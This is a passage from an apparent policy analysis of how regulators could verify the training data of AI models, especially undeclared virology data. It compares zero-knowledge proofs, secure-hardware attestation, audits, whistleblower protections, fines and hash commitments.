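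Proof that a large model was trained on that dataset is much further off. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes training as orders of magnitude more complex to prove than running a finished model. *OVIG* still describes proofs as costly and hard to deploy for routine training of large models. Researchers have made more progress on proofs for fine-tuning methods that freeze the large model and train only a small added part. *VeriLoRA* (2025) claims to be the first such proof system for language models. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per training step with sequences of 2,048 tokens.

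If each step covers one such sequence, proving a run on the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models would take about a month on one machine. Model B's 300 billion tokens would take almost 80 years, even though the proof would cover only the small added part. Developers could divide the work among many machines, but the total machine time would be the same.

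*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this computation by proving less. The developer commits to its finished model, an auditor then picks some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. The proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the operations that the system covers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that the computation needed for this kind of proof does not depend on how long the model trained. An auditor could choose virology papers and learn how well a secret model predicts them, which may indicate danger better than the share of its training data on that subject. But the result would not show what data the model was trained on.

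### Secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area that the computer's owner can't read or change, and they can sign a statement about which program ran there and on what data. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses this feature in Intel processors and NVIDIA's H100 chips to certify facts about language models and their data, including dataset statistics, pretraining and fine-tuning. A training set is too large to fit in the protected area, so the software fingerprints each document as it arrives from the disk. The combined fingerprint doesn't depend on the order of the documents.

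The overhead was below 11% for common operations. The researchers aimed to add little overhead to work that already ran in protected mode, so this figure may not include the overhead of protected mode itself. Even so, secure hardware is far faster than zero-knowledge proofs.

It could also let a regulator measure the share of training data on a subject such as virology. The regulator's classifier could count the relevant tokens inside the protected area, and neither side would see what the other had supplied. The computing cost would be modest, because Model A's data would contain about 18 billion documents of average length, less than a tenth of the number that Ai2 cleaned and scored for about $11,300.

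This approach is vulnerable to anyone with physical access to the hardware. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave out physical attacks, such as intercepting signals between the processor and memory, and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. An outside hacker would struggle to carry out a physical attack, but a developer that owns the data centre already has access. Regulators would also have to trust Intel and NVIDIA. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips, and all of them would have to take part.

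A signed record of the training run would cover both declared and undeclared data, because the fingerprint would include everything that entered the run. The developer could still train the model further on other machines, so the verifier would have to compare the weights from the certified run with those of the released model. Anyone could do this for an open-weight model. If a company offers a model only through its own servers, the verifier would also need evidence that the answers come from the certified weights, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* treats as a separate kind of proof. The run would also have to start from random weights or from a model with a certified history, because otherwise the developer could hide virology data in an earlier run.

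*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which no party wants to trust another, secure hardware when both sides trust its manufacturer, and sampling when there is a lot of material to check quickly.

### Auditors, insiders and fines

Regulators rely on auditors, insiders and penalties to check most other business records, and do not need new cryptography to do it. An auditor inside the company could read the data-loading logs, run a classifier on the files and ask for invoices from journal publishers. Invoices and interviews may be better than any of the technical methods at finding undeclared data, because they do not require guessing where in the training run it is.

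A suitable auditor is hard to find. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues argue that trusted third parties are rarely practical, because they need rare expertise, strong security and access to trade secrets, and often no candidate is acceptable to both sides. They also note that a financial audit of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, costs an average of $13 million. That comparison supports ordinary audits as well as the kind they propose. If large companies already pay that much for financial audits, a data audit costing a few hundred thousand dollars would not be an unreasonable burden on a frontier developer, though it would be a much heavier one on a small developer.

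An auditor could also use the compute figure to check the data figure. If Model B's developer declared only 240 billion of its 300 billion tokens, the cloud company's meter would show a quarter more compute than the declared data needed. An auditor with independently measured compute could therefore detect a large omission without anyone seeing the data. The auditor could not detect the extra virology in Model A this way, because it would add less than half a percent to the compute, or tell whether a developer had replaced declared text with virology.

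Employees are the most likely to know about undeclared data, since several of them would have to obtain, clean and load it. Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. California's SB 53 protects only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that may not include the engineers who prepare training data. A whistleblower can reveal a hidden dataset at almost no cost to the regulator, but regulators can't rely on one coming forward, and the absence of a report is not evidence that a declaration is true.

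Fines make imperfect checks more useful. Choi and colleagues assume that a developer will lie only if it expects not to be caught, so a check does not have to catch every lie. The expected cost of lying is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. If a company with a turnover of €10 billion misled the AI Office, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be €300 million, so a one-in-ten chance of detection gives an expected cost of €30 million. SB 53 allows at most $1 million for each violation, including false statements about catastrophic risk, so the same chance of detection gives an expected cost of $100,000 per violation.

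Fines work only if a regulator can later prove that a statement was false, but datasets change or disappear. A rule could require developers to send the regulator hashes of the final training data and of each released model's weights when training ends. This would cost almost nothing and reveal nothing about the contents. The developer could not later pass off a cleaner dataset as the original, though the hashes would not prove that the model was trained on that data. If the developer also had to keep the data, the regulator could test the claim years later through an audit, a whistleblower's copy of the files or a better proof system.
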